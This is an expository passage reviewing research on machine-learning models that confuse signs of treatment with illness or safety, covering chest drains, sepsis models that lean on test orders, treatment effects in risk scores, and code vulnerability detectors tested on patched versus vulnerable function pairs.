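In all the evidence so far, reliance on the drain is inferred from scores, but in one case a model's written answer stated it directly. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning about a film before listing the findings. It once reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there and, when asked for its evidence, cited the chest drain. Myronenko and colleagues suspect that drains and pneumothoraces occurred together too often in the training data.

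The way they prepared that data may have contributed. They had only 100 recordings of radiologists thinking aloud, so they used a language model to rewrite 100,000 hospital reports in the same style, and told it to remove all references to earlier examinations. That would have deleted many sentences that could teach a model that a drain may still be in place after a collapsed lung has re-expanded, such as a remark that a pneumothorax had resolved since the last X-ray.

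This is a single case, and Myronenko and colleagues don't report how often it happens. A model's explanation, given after its answer, also may not describe what produced that answer. The researchers see the explanation as an advantage, because a radiologist who reads that the evidence for a pneumothorax is a tube can dismiss the finding at once, which a score of 0.9 alone would not allow.

### A system with separate labels for drains

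The best result on the other side comes from Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*. They tested Annalise CXR, a commercial system trained to report 124 separate findings, including chest drains. In principle, such a system should be less likely to treat a drain as part of what a pneumothorax looks like, because the two have separate labels in its training data.

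Three specialist chest radiologists labelled 2,557 examinations, with access to each patient's earlier and later images, reports and any chest CT scans. For a simple pneumothorax, the system's AUROC was 0.981 on all examinations and 0.986 on those without a drain. For a tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe toward the other side, the figures were 0.997 and 0.998. The system detected untreated cases at least as well as the rest, with AUROCs far above CheXNet's 0.77, which shows that a chest X-ray model need not depend on the drain to find a collapsed lung.

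Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels. They point out that the system's score fell most, to 0.968, on patients who were not upright, and that position was the only characteristic they examined that was not among the 124 labels. This is weak circumstantial support because, as they acknowledge, a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. The drop was also small enough to be chance.

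Their test has the same gap as most of the others. To measure performance without drains, they removed every examination with a drain, including those with no pneumothorax. That leaves out the comparison on which CheXNet failed. By their counts, 280 examinations showed a drain, and 179 of those had no simple pneumothorax. Pairs of an undrained pneumothorax and one of these 179 make up only 3 percent of the comparisons behind the overall 0.981. The system could have ranked nearly half of those pairs wrongly and still reached 0.981, provided it made no mistakes on drained pneumothoraces. An error rate that high is unlikely in a system this accurate, but the study is still much stronger evidence against missed emergencies than against false alarms on patients who have recovered.

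There are other reasons for caution. Only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain, and the test examinations came from the same population as the training data. The company that sells the system paid for the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were seconded to it. The other two included Oakden-Rayner, whose audit had raised the problem.

An IBM group had reported a similar result a year earlier. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that first locates the lungs, then looks for a pneumothorax in the whole image and in the most suspicious patches. Like Annalise CXR, it was also trained to identify chest tubes. The paper reports comparable performance on images with and without tubes. Other groups have tried different ways to reduce the reliance on drains. For example, Rueckel and colleagues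 trained a network with the pneumothorax marked on the film, and Kina and Petersen recalibrated a finished model.

However, separate labels may not be enough. The reasoning model that cited a drain had also learned from separate labels for "Pneumothorax" and "Support Devices", and was rewarded equally for getting each one right. The second label covers every kind of tube, line and implant, so the model could predict it without learning what a chest drain is for. Seah and colleagues' labels singled out the drain. None of the studies described here compared otherwise identical systems trained with and without such a label, so its contribution to the good result remains a plausible guess.

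### Plates and screws in bone X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also looked at a sign of treatment outside the chest, using MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The abnormal X-rays include fractures, worn joints and bone tumours, but also metal hardware such as the plates and screws surgeons use to hold a broken bone together. They trained a network on 13,942 cases, tested it on 714, and split the results by type of abnormality. They report an AUROC of 0.98 for hardware, 0.86 for fractures, 0.76 for worn joints and 0.91 overall.

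The network was thus better at recognizing repaired bones than broken ones, even though hardware appeared in only 11 percent of the abnormal films and fractures in 30 percent. The films with hardware were also labelled less consistently, as the original radiologists had marked 85 percent of them as abnormal, compared with 92 percent of those with fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that metal is easier to see because it is much denser than anything else in the picture and shows up as a bright, sharply bounded shape. That agrees with the experiments on prominent shortcuts described earlier, in which networks relied on a conspicuous feature rather than a more reliable one.

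Still, this mistake differs from the one with the chest drain because MURA's definition counts a film with a plate in it as abnormal, so a high score is correct even if the bone healed years ago. The label puts the hazard and the fix in the same category, and the network learned that category. The overall 0.91 would therefore mislead an emergency department that wanted to find new fractures. Training the network more carefully on the same labels would not help, because the department would need a label that separates broken bones from mended ones.

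## Do models of patient records predict illness or the care already given?

An X-ray may show one or two signs of treatment, but a patient's record contains many, because it lists what doctors prescribed, ordered and did. PREDICT, the New Zealand model described earlier, estimates one woman's five-year cardiovascular risk at 11 percent if she takes blood pressure medication and 8 percent if she does not.

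Some invented numbers show how both figures can be right even though the drug helps her. Suppose that, among women whose records match hers in every input except the drug, those with a history of high blood pressure would have a risk of 15 percent without the drug and the others 7 percent, and that the drug cuts anyone's risk by a quarter. If every woman on the drug has such a history, the risk in that group is about 11 percent. If one in eight of the women not taking it also has the history, the average risk there is 8 percent. The model describes both groups correctly. But a woman who stops taking her pills keeps her history, so her risk rises to 15 percent rather than falling to 8. This can't be seen from her systolic blood pressure, a normal 120, because the drug may be keeping it there.

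### Three ways of handling treatment

PREDICT's developers included treatment as an input. According to van Geloven and colleagues, changing such an input shows the effect of the treatment only if the other inputs account for every common cause of the treatment and the illness, none of them is a consequence of the treatment, and the way people came to be in the data doesn't distort the comparison. For example, suppose that people who rarely exercise and people with symptoms are both more likely to use a COVID-19 app. Users who exercise a lot will then often be there because they have symptoms, so exercise will look dangerous.

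A British model of COVID-19 deaths, built on the records of more than 17 million adults, gave current smokers a lower risk of death than non-smokers. Smoking causes lung disease, which makes COVID-19 more dangerous, but the model had separate inputs for lung disease, so it did not attribute all of smoking's harm to smoking. Those inputs could even make smoking look protective, because they led the model to compare smokers and non-smokers who both had lung disease. The non-smokers must have got the disease some other way, perhaps through a genetic weakness that also makes COVID-19 deadlier. The model's developers warned against interpreting it causally, but France still nearly excluded smokers from its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

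Some developers leave out treated patients, hoping to learn what happens without treatment. With the PREDICT data, this would again give the woman an estimate of about 8 percent, because the model would be trained on the same untreated women. Excluding women who start the drug later adds another bias. A woman who starts in the third year had no heart attack before then, so dropping her removes a healthy case from the untreated group and makes going without the drug look more dangerous than it is.

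Using data only from treated patients fails in the same way. A review cited by van Geloven and colleagues covers 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Data from those patients alone cannot show how a patient would do without the machine.

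Developers can also ignore treatment, in which case the model predicts risk under current care. QRISK3, which family doctors in the UK use when deciding whether to offer statins, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers ignored statins that people began during those ten years. Someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people started taking statins in year three. According to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, the previous version was recalibrated every year to keep up with changes in the population. Such updates keep the predictions accurate but also build in the latest prescribing habits.

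For statins, the distortion seems modest. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (Xu, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) adjusted a model built on UK primary care records by assuming statins cut risk by 25 percent. Predicted risks rose, especially for people between 60 and 70, but Xu and colleagues judged the clinical relevance to be limited.

### Asthma patients who looked safe

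Ignoring treatment is much more dangerous when one group of patients receives far more of it than the rest. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

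Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Without hospital care, their risk of death would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the model's prediction of low risk would have sent them home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

Here treatment made the score too low, not too high as in the chest drain error. The treatment came after the prediction, so it left no sign in the inputs, but it changed the outcomes the model learned from. Searching the inputs for treatment would not have revealed the problem.

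The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct the weight by hand. They assumed that the networks had learned the pattern too, and they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnancy, which a network might link to lower risk because pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive unusually intensive care.

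Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 patients in the same project to train a model that graphs each input's contribution. The asthma pattern reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect the same cause.

An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it, but neither edit gives a reliable estimate of risk. Deleting it gives asthma patients the same score as similar patients without asthma, which is still too low if asthma patients face a much higher risk without intensive care. Other inputs linked to asthma, such as wheezing, may also lower the score. Redrawing the graph requires estimating how dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients who don't receive intensive care, and the data contain few such patients.

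The graphs also showed that a zero for a blood test of kidney function lowered the predicted risk of death. A zero meant that nobody had done the test. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tended not to order it for patients who looked healthy.

### What a test order reveals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so many hospitals run a model that scores each patient's risk every few minutes. A doctor who suspects sepsis typically orders antibiotics, a blood culture to look for bacteria, and a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood of severely ill patients. All three orders appear in the record before any results do, and a model can learn that patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis.

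Only the antibiotics are a fix in the strict sense, but all three orders show that somebody has already noticed the problem. The mistake differs from the one with the chest drain because a patient who has just started antibiotics for sepsis is usually still ill, whereas a patient whose lung has re-expanded no longer has the problem. An alarm for a patient who is still ill is correct, but the doctor already knows about the illness.

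Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, call this problem diagnostic suspicion bias. Among the emergency patients in their training data, 51 percent of those without sepsis never had a lactate test, compared with 1 percent of those with sepsis. From these figures, a model using only whether the test was ordered, not its result, would have an AUROC of 0.75, while their model based on age, sex and vital signs at arrival reached 0.78. In a retrospective test, the order would therefore look almost as good as measurements of the patient, but it would be useless as an early warning because it might come hours into the visit.

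The absence of a test order can do more harm. Prasad and colleagues discuss a published sepsis model, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, that replaced every missing result with −9,999. For lactate, that is lower, and so more reassuring, than any real result could be. If a doctor doesn't suspect sepsis in a patient who has it and so orders no tests, a model of this kind may give a low score, which the doctor could take as another reason not to test. Prasad and colleagues present this as a theoretical risk and did not measure how often it occurs, but they cite a review of 107 prediction algorithms, none of which accounted for doctors choosing whom to test.

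### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software that serves 54 percent of US patients by its chief executive's count, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024). Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, and its inputs included antibiotic orders.

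The training labels for Epic's sepsis model also depended on doctors. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model at Michigan, said in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained it to find cases doctors had already caught, at the time they caught them. Using a definition closer to those of US health agencies, his group measured an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

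Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then tested whether the model could identify patients with sepsis before their doctors did, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9 percent of them with sepsis, and took the model's highest score in each stay up to a chosen cut-off time. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

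| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, only 5 percent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, about the same as in a random sample of the hospital's patients. When Kamran and colleagues used each kind of order separately as the cut-off, the AUROC fell most with blood cultures, to 0.53, and least with fluids, to 0.61. They point out that doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. The small effect of fluids is less informative, because doctors ordered them in only 29 percent of the sepsis cases, typically around the time the patient met the criteria.

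However, some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is due to the earlier cut-off leaving the model with less information about the patient, not just to the loss of orders. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the comparison is fair, more than half of the Epic model's drop would have happened even if it had not relied on orders.

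The scoring method may have lowered both results further. A septic patient's scores stop counting at the first order, often within hours of admission, whereas a patient who never receives such an order has the whole stay to reach a high score. This could explain a result below 0.5. The model still works poorly as an early warning, because four out of five septic patients had not triggered an alert by the time a doctor acted.

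### Does version 2 find sepsis before doctors do?

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from many decision trees, that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. They compared its scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria with its scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The lead times in the table are medians for only those patients whom the model flagged in time, at a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

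| Health system | AUROC before criteria | AUROC before first order | Lead over criteria | Lead over first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 with the earlier cut-off, a much smaller drop than in Kamran and colleagues' test of version 1. Version 2 also did better than version 1 on the same patients at every site. But only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

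A warning's lead over the first order matters more than its lead over the formal criteria, because patients may meet the criteria long after they need treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used set of criteria that Wong and colleagues also used. The clinicians may have been quicker to treat on paper than on a busy ward, but a warning two hours before the criteria are met may well be too late to help.

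A more serious problem with the label is that Sepsis-3 counts a patient as possibly infected only if a doctor has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore contains no patients whose sepsis went untreated. This kind of test can show that a model detects sepsis earlier than doctors do, but not that it finds cases they miss.

The test also left out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. These patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using the model's scores that early without one. Somebody has to order a blood count too. Among Prasad and colleagues' training patients, 11 percent of those without sepsis had no white cell count, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those with it. Cutting off the scores at the first lactate, culture or antibiotic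 order doesn't remove weaker signs of clinicians' concern, such as a blood count order.

Doctors in Wong and colleagues' study could also see the alerts. If an alert led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders could help the patient count as a confirmed case, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced version 2, which suggests that this effect was small.

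### The result depends on when sepsis begins

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that difficulty by running version 2 without showing its scores to clinicians. They used 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and compared Sepsis-3 with two other definitions, SEP-1, from the US agency that runs Medicare, and the Adult Sepsis Event, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for SEP-1, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event.

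Dutta and colleagues then discarded all scores from after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC did not fall for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event, but the study set the onset of Sepsis-3 at the first culture or antibiotic, so the original test had already stopped at about that point. Cultures and antibiotics also help to set the onset of an Adult Sepsis Event. The AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1, which provides a more meaningful test because its onset depends on signs of inflammation and failing organs.

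The difference was much larger when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 then fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This doesn't fit the conclusion in their discussion that performance did not degrade significantly under any definition when they used only predictions from before clinical recognition.

This drop is not clear evidence that version 2 relies on lactate orders either. The area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to be higher when more of the patients are ill, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. A model that had only lost information would normally do worse on both measures. One possible explanation is that the analysis excluded patients who never had a lactate test, most of whom were presumably easy to recognize as healthy. Wong and colleagues kept such patients in their comparison, and a cut-off at the lactate order lowered their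 AUROCs by at most 0.02.

Easy cases also raise the headline figures. In 68 percent of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, the patient went home from the emergency department. For patients admitted from there to the hospital, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Kamran and colleagues tested version 1 only on admitted patients, so comparing its 0.62 with the 0.8 or 0.9 for version 2 exaggerates the improvement. The comparisons on the same patients are better evidence of progress.

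Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, question the use of one score per patient. They ran version 2, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system. With the usual single score per patient, its AUROC was 0.86. When they tested its predictions every hour for sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual method doesn't count false alerts long before a septic patient's onset, and most patients without sepsis went home too soon to trigger many. The hourly comparison also excludes any advantage the model gets from sepsis being most common soon after arrival. The 0.62 therefore isn't evidence that the model relies on orders, but it shows that a model with a high AUROC per patient can still give poor warnings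 from hour to hour.

### How far the newer models have escaped

Version 2 seems to avoid the worst of the problem. At four health systems, it ranked patients nearly as well before their doctors acted as it did afterwards, whereas version 1 could not rank them at all before that point. How Epic achieved this is less clear. Wong and colleagues write that Epic addressed earlier concerns about the method, including the use of antibiotics as inputs. But Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among the inputs, so the model still uses at least some record of treatment.

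A model can also avoid using orders entirely. Prasad and colleagues' model used only vital signs, age and sex, and its AUROC at four hospitals was 0.74 to 0.79. Adding a history of major illness and three yes-or-no questions that staff could answer at arrival raised the range to 0.78 to 0.83. Most of the figures for version 2 are higher, but the comparison is unfair to the simpler models because their study deliberately included many patients who looked septic but weren't. The simpler models would also produce a score for a patient whom nobody had yet thought to test.

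Such patients have the most to gain from an alert, but there is still little evidence that version 2 finds them. To get that evidence, physicians would have to review the records of patients who never received antibiotics, identify those who had sepsis, and check whether the model had scored them highly. A longer lead time or a higher AUROC under Sepsis-3 would not show this, because that definition counts untreated patients as healthy.

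## Can vulnerability detectors tell patched code from vulnerable code?

Hospitals rarely have two X-rays of a patient that differ only in the treatment, but software projects keep something close to it. When a programmer repairs a security flaw, the project's change log preserves the code from just before and just after. This function, written in C, has a common kind of flaw:

```c
void save_name(const char *input, size_t len) {
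    char name[16];
    memcpy(name, input, len);
    store(name, len);
}
```

It sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a name, then copies `len` bytes into them. If somebody sends 500 bytes, the copy runs past the end and overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take over the program. The repair, or patch, adds a bounds check before the copy:

```c
    if (len > sizeof(name))
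        return;
    memcpy(name, input, len);
```

The hazard here is the flaw, which security researchers call a vulnerability. The patch is the fix, and the check it adds is the sign of that fix. Unlike a chest drain, which a doctor can remove once the lung has healed, the check has to stay, because deleting it brings the flaw back. A detector can therefore ignore the drain but not the check. It must also determine whether the check works, since the line `if (len > 1024)` would look much the same but protect nothing.

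### The paired test

A paired test shows a model the vulnerable and patched versions of a function separately. The model's pair-correct rate is the share of pairs in which it flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. The model can also flag both, clear both, or reverse the pair by clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the patched one. The drain error would produce reversed pairs, because a model that treated an added check as a sign of trouble would be more likely to flag the function after the patch.

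Risse and Böhme (2023) introduced an early test of this kind, VulnPatchPairs, in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. They took 13,100 C functions that an existing benchmark labelled vulnerable and added the patched version of each. Six models that scored 63 to 69 percent accuracy on the original benchmark scored 29 to 53 percent on the pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent.

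In *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, Ullah, Han and colleagues found similar trouble in eight language models, all of which flagged patched code as still vulnerable. They tested the models on SecLLMHolmes, a benchmark of 228 pieces of code that includes hand-written pairs of vulnerable and patched code and 15 real flaws with their patches. GPT-4 did best, answering up to 43 of the 48 hand-written examples correctly, but it made many mistakes on the real ones.

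Part of the problem was mislabelled data. Researchers usually label code automatically by assuming that every function changed in a security fix was vulnerable, but programmers often adjust nearby functions at the same time. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked samples of 50 functions labelled vulnerable and found that only 36 percent of the labels in VulnPatchPairs were correct. Their own dataset, PrimeVul, uses stricter labelling rules, and 86 to 92 percent of its sampled labels were correct. It also includes a paired test, on which GPT-4 labelled both the vulnerable and the patched version correctly in only 12.9 percent of pairs, even when it reasoned step by step.

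### What a model can score without reading the code

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (September 2026), Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 language models on such pairs. To interpret the results, they compared each model with a null model, a hypothetical detector that ignores the code and flags any function with a fixed probability, *p*.

The null model flags each version in a pair independently with probability *p*. It therefore flags both versions with probability *p*² and clears both with probability (1 − *p*)². It flags only the vulnerable version, which is the pair-correct result, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and it is equally likely to flag only the patched one. If *p* is 0.8, it flags both versions in 64 percent of pairs, only the vulnerable version in 16 percent, only the patched version in 16 percent and neither in 4 percent.

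Many papers report a different measure, F1, which is a kind of average of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions flagged). It is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. Half of the functions in a paired test are vulnerable, so the null model's precision is 0.5 whatever the value of *p*. Its recall is *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*). At *p* = 0.8 this is 0.62, which looks respectable even though the model doesn't read the code. F1 keeps rising with *p* and reaches 0.67 when the model flags every function, at which point its pair-correct rate is zero.

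The null model also shows why it is misleading to call a detector worse than a coin toss, as people often do. A coin, with *p* = 0.5, gives different answers to two nearly identical functions half of the time. It is pair-correct 25 percent of the time, more often than 65 of the 68 models, but it also reverses another 25 percent of pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed rate from the pair-correct rate to get a net score, which is zero for the null model at any *p*. The net score also equals the share of vulnerable functions a model flags minus the share of patched functions it flags.

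### Most verdicts ignore the patch

The main test used 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. For half of the pairs, someone had confirmed the flaw by running the program. Each model judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted. The table lists the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk accessed through commercial services, ordered by net score, with the null model for comparison.

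| Model | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.52 |
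| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.61 |
| Null model, *p* = 0.8 | 16% | 64% | 4% | 16% | 0.62 |

GPT-5.2 flagged 93 percent of the vulnerable functions and 84 percent of the patched ones. Its F1 of 0.67 is among the best in the table, but flagging every function would give the same score. Across these models and six sets of pairs, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (0.86) and only weakly with how often it classified both correctly (0.16).

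The other 61 models were smaller and had public weights. The best of them matched Grok 4.3, but 37 had net scores statistically indistinguishable from zero. Seven models tuned for security work all scored close to zero. Raising the output limit or having another language model read the verdicts made little difference, except for a few models. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, so the table does not show how well the best current systems perform.

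The models weren't answering at random, however. Opus 4.8 flagged 63 percent of all functions. Random flagging at that rate would flag both versions in 40 percent of pairs and clear both in 14 percent, but Opus flagged both in 53 percent and cleared both in 27 percent. It was responding mostly to something the two versions share, which could be what the function does or how it is written. The same was true of nearly every model in the study.

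These models mostly failed to respond to the fix, which is a different failure from the drain error. If added checks had generally raised suspicion, reversed pairs would have outnumbered correct ones, but Opus correctly judged 177 of the 196 pairs (90 percent) on which it gave different verdicts. Even Qwen3-8B, which had the second-lowest rate in the table after DeepSeek-V3.2, correctly judged 65 percent of the pairs it separated. Only one of the 68 models had a net score clearly below zero.

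The paired test can't rule out that a check raises the score somewhat, because removing the flaw may lower the score by as much. A yes-or-no verdict would also hide any change too small to cross the model's threshold.

### What happens when only the sign changes

A more direct experiment would add a redundant check to a function that is already safe and see whether the score rises. In a related experiment, Ullah and colleagues gave vulnerable programs a sign of a fix. They added sanitizing functions, which are meant to make input safe, but used them in ways that left the flaw in place.

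This made some models less likely to flag vulnerable code. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 misjudged 5 of 9 such programs that it had judged correctly before the change, and a version of Google's PaLM 2 misjudged 6. But GPT-4 made no new mistakes with either of the two other prompts. Reassuring names had a similar effect. When Ullah and colleagues renamed an unsafe function "non_vulnerable", some models went from right to wrong on 9 of 12 answers, although GPT-4 did so on at most 3. These are small tests of models from 2023, but where the added sign had an effect, it made dangerous code look safe, which is the reverse of the drain error.

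Risse and Böhme's results are the best hint of a true drain error in software. Three of their six models were well below 50 percent accurate on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, at 41, 34 and 29 percent. Because the test has equal numbers of each, a model can score below 50 percent only if it flags patched functions more often than vulnerable ones. For the model at 29 percent, the difference is about 41 percentage points. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models cannot generalize to this kind of test, but they don't explain why the results fell below chance.

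Wrong labels don't explain the result well. If neither version of a function is vulnerable, a model that treats them alike still gets one right, which pulls accuracy toward 50 percent. A preference for flagging longer functions could contribute, since patches usually add code. Formatting differences may also have affected the models, because the vulnerable functions came from the existing benchmark, while Risse and Böhme extracted the patched ones from the projects. A 41-point gap is suspiciously large for edits that are often only a line or two.

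Cichoń and Dmitruk found no such reversal when they ran their seven commercially served models on 200 pairs from the same collection. The net scores were low but positive, from 0.01 to 0.10. The below-chance results may therefore be specific to the older models or to the way they were trained. The accuracy figures don't show whether the added checks contributed to those results.

### Information that does not reach the verdict

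A model that classifies both versions the same way may still represent the difference internally. Cichoń and Dmitruk looked for this with probes like those that Pedersen and colleagues attached to MedCLIP. They trained each probe on labelled pairs to predict whether code was vulnerable from a language model's internal activity, then checked how often the probe scored a vulnerable function above its patched version.

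For six open models, the probes ranked 81 to 82 percent of pairs correctly. The models' written verdicts scored 50 to 57 percent when ties were counted as half right. A lack of usable information in the code therefore can't fully explain the low scores on the paired test.

But the probes may not have detected vulnerabilities either. The patched version was longer in 87.5 percent of pairs, so always calling the shorter version vulnerable would beat the probes. To control for this, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5 percent. The probes had evidently learned something besides length, because the median probe across 67 models still ranked 78 percent of these pairs correctly, compared with 64 percent for a method based on word frequencies.

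The probes did much worse on the 125 pairs in which the patch had removed code, with a median of 55 percent, close to chance. They seem to have learned to recognize the kind of code that patches add, and to treat it as evidence of safety. This rule works well in a training set of patch pairs, because the version with the extra check is nearly always the safe one. It would be dangerous for judging new patches, since a probe that relied on it might mark a function as safe whether its check had the right limit or a wrong one, such as `if (len > 1024)`.

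The comparison with the model's verdicts is also uneven. The probes learned from labelled examples and only had to rank two versions of a function, while the model had to judge each version without seeing the other. It is also unclear whether the models use the information the probes found. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tried "activation oracles", add-ons that let a model answer questions about internal activity. When they asked whether the code ended with a bounds check or a similar safeguard, the probability of "yes" was at most 5 percentage points higher for the patched version. Either the internal activity only weakly reflects the check, or the oracles are poor at detecting it.

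### The semantic trap

Developers can also train a language model specifically to find vulnerabilities, typically on vulnerable functions mixed with unrelated safe ones. If the vulnerable functions tend to parse files or copy memory and the safe ones do not, the model can learn to recognize the kind of function rather than the flaw. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, call this the semantic trap.

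They trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on such data, then tested them on vulnerable functions, patched versions and unrelated safe functions. In a second round of training, the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Training | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Unrelated safe functions flagged |
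|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97–98% | 94–95% | 22–30% |
| Verdict with reasoning | 46–69% | 40–65% | 21–30% |

The models trained only on verdicts classified most unrelated functions as not vulnerable but flagged almost all the patched ones. Here too, patching a function did not make the models more likely to flag it. The share flagged fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, far too little to be useful.

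Huang and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning reduces the problem, at the expense of more missed vulnerabilities. However, false alarms fell mostly because the models flagged fewer functions, both vulnerable and patched. The gap in flagging rates between the two grew to only 3 to 6 points. Training on the patch pairs didn't solve the problem either. Models trained that way without reasoning were 56 to 58 percent accurate on new pairs.

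The figure of 94 to 95 percent may overstate how common this error is. The verdict-only models caught 97 to 98 percent of vulnerable functions in the paired test but only 80 to 85 percent in the test with unrelated code, even though both datasets draw on the same vulnerable functions. This is possibly because Huang and colleagues split the two datasets into training and test sets separately, so many vulnerable functions in the paired test could have been in the models' training data. A model that had memorized a vulnerable function would probably label the patched version vulnerable too. It would still be failing to respond to the patch, but it might fail less often on new code.

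When Huang and colleagues trained verdict-only models on pairs, the models performed somewhat better on patches that changed more code, but the correlations were weak, all below 0.1 in size. Small patches may also be harder for anyone to judge, so the difference isn't strong evidence that the models used a shortcut.

### Copies that somebody has already patched

Tools that do not use machine learning can have the same problem. Programmers often copy code from one project to another, flaws included, so security teams use clone detectors to search for code that resembles a known vulnerable function. A patch may change only a line or two, leaving the code so similar to the original that the detector still flags it.

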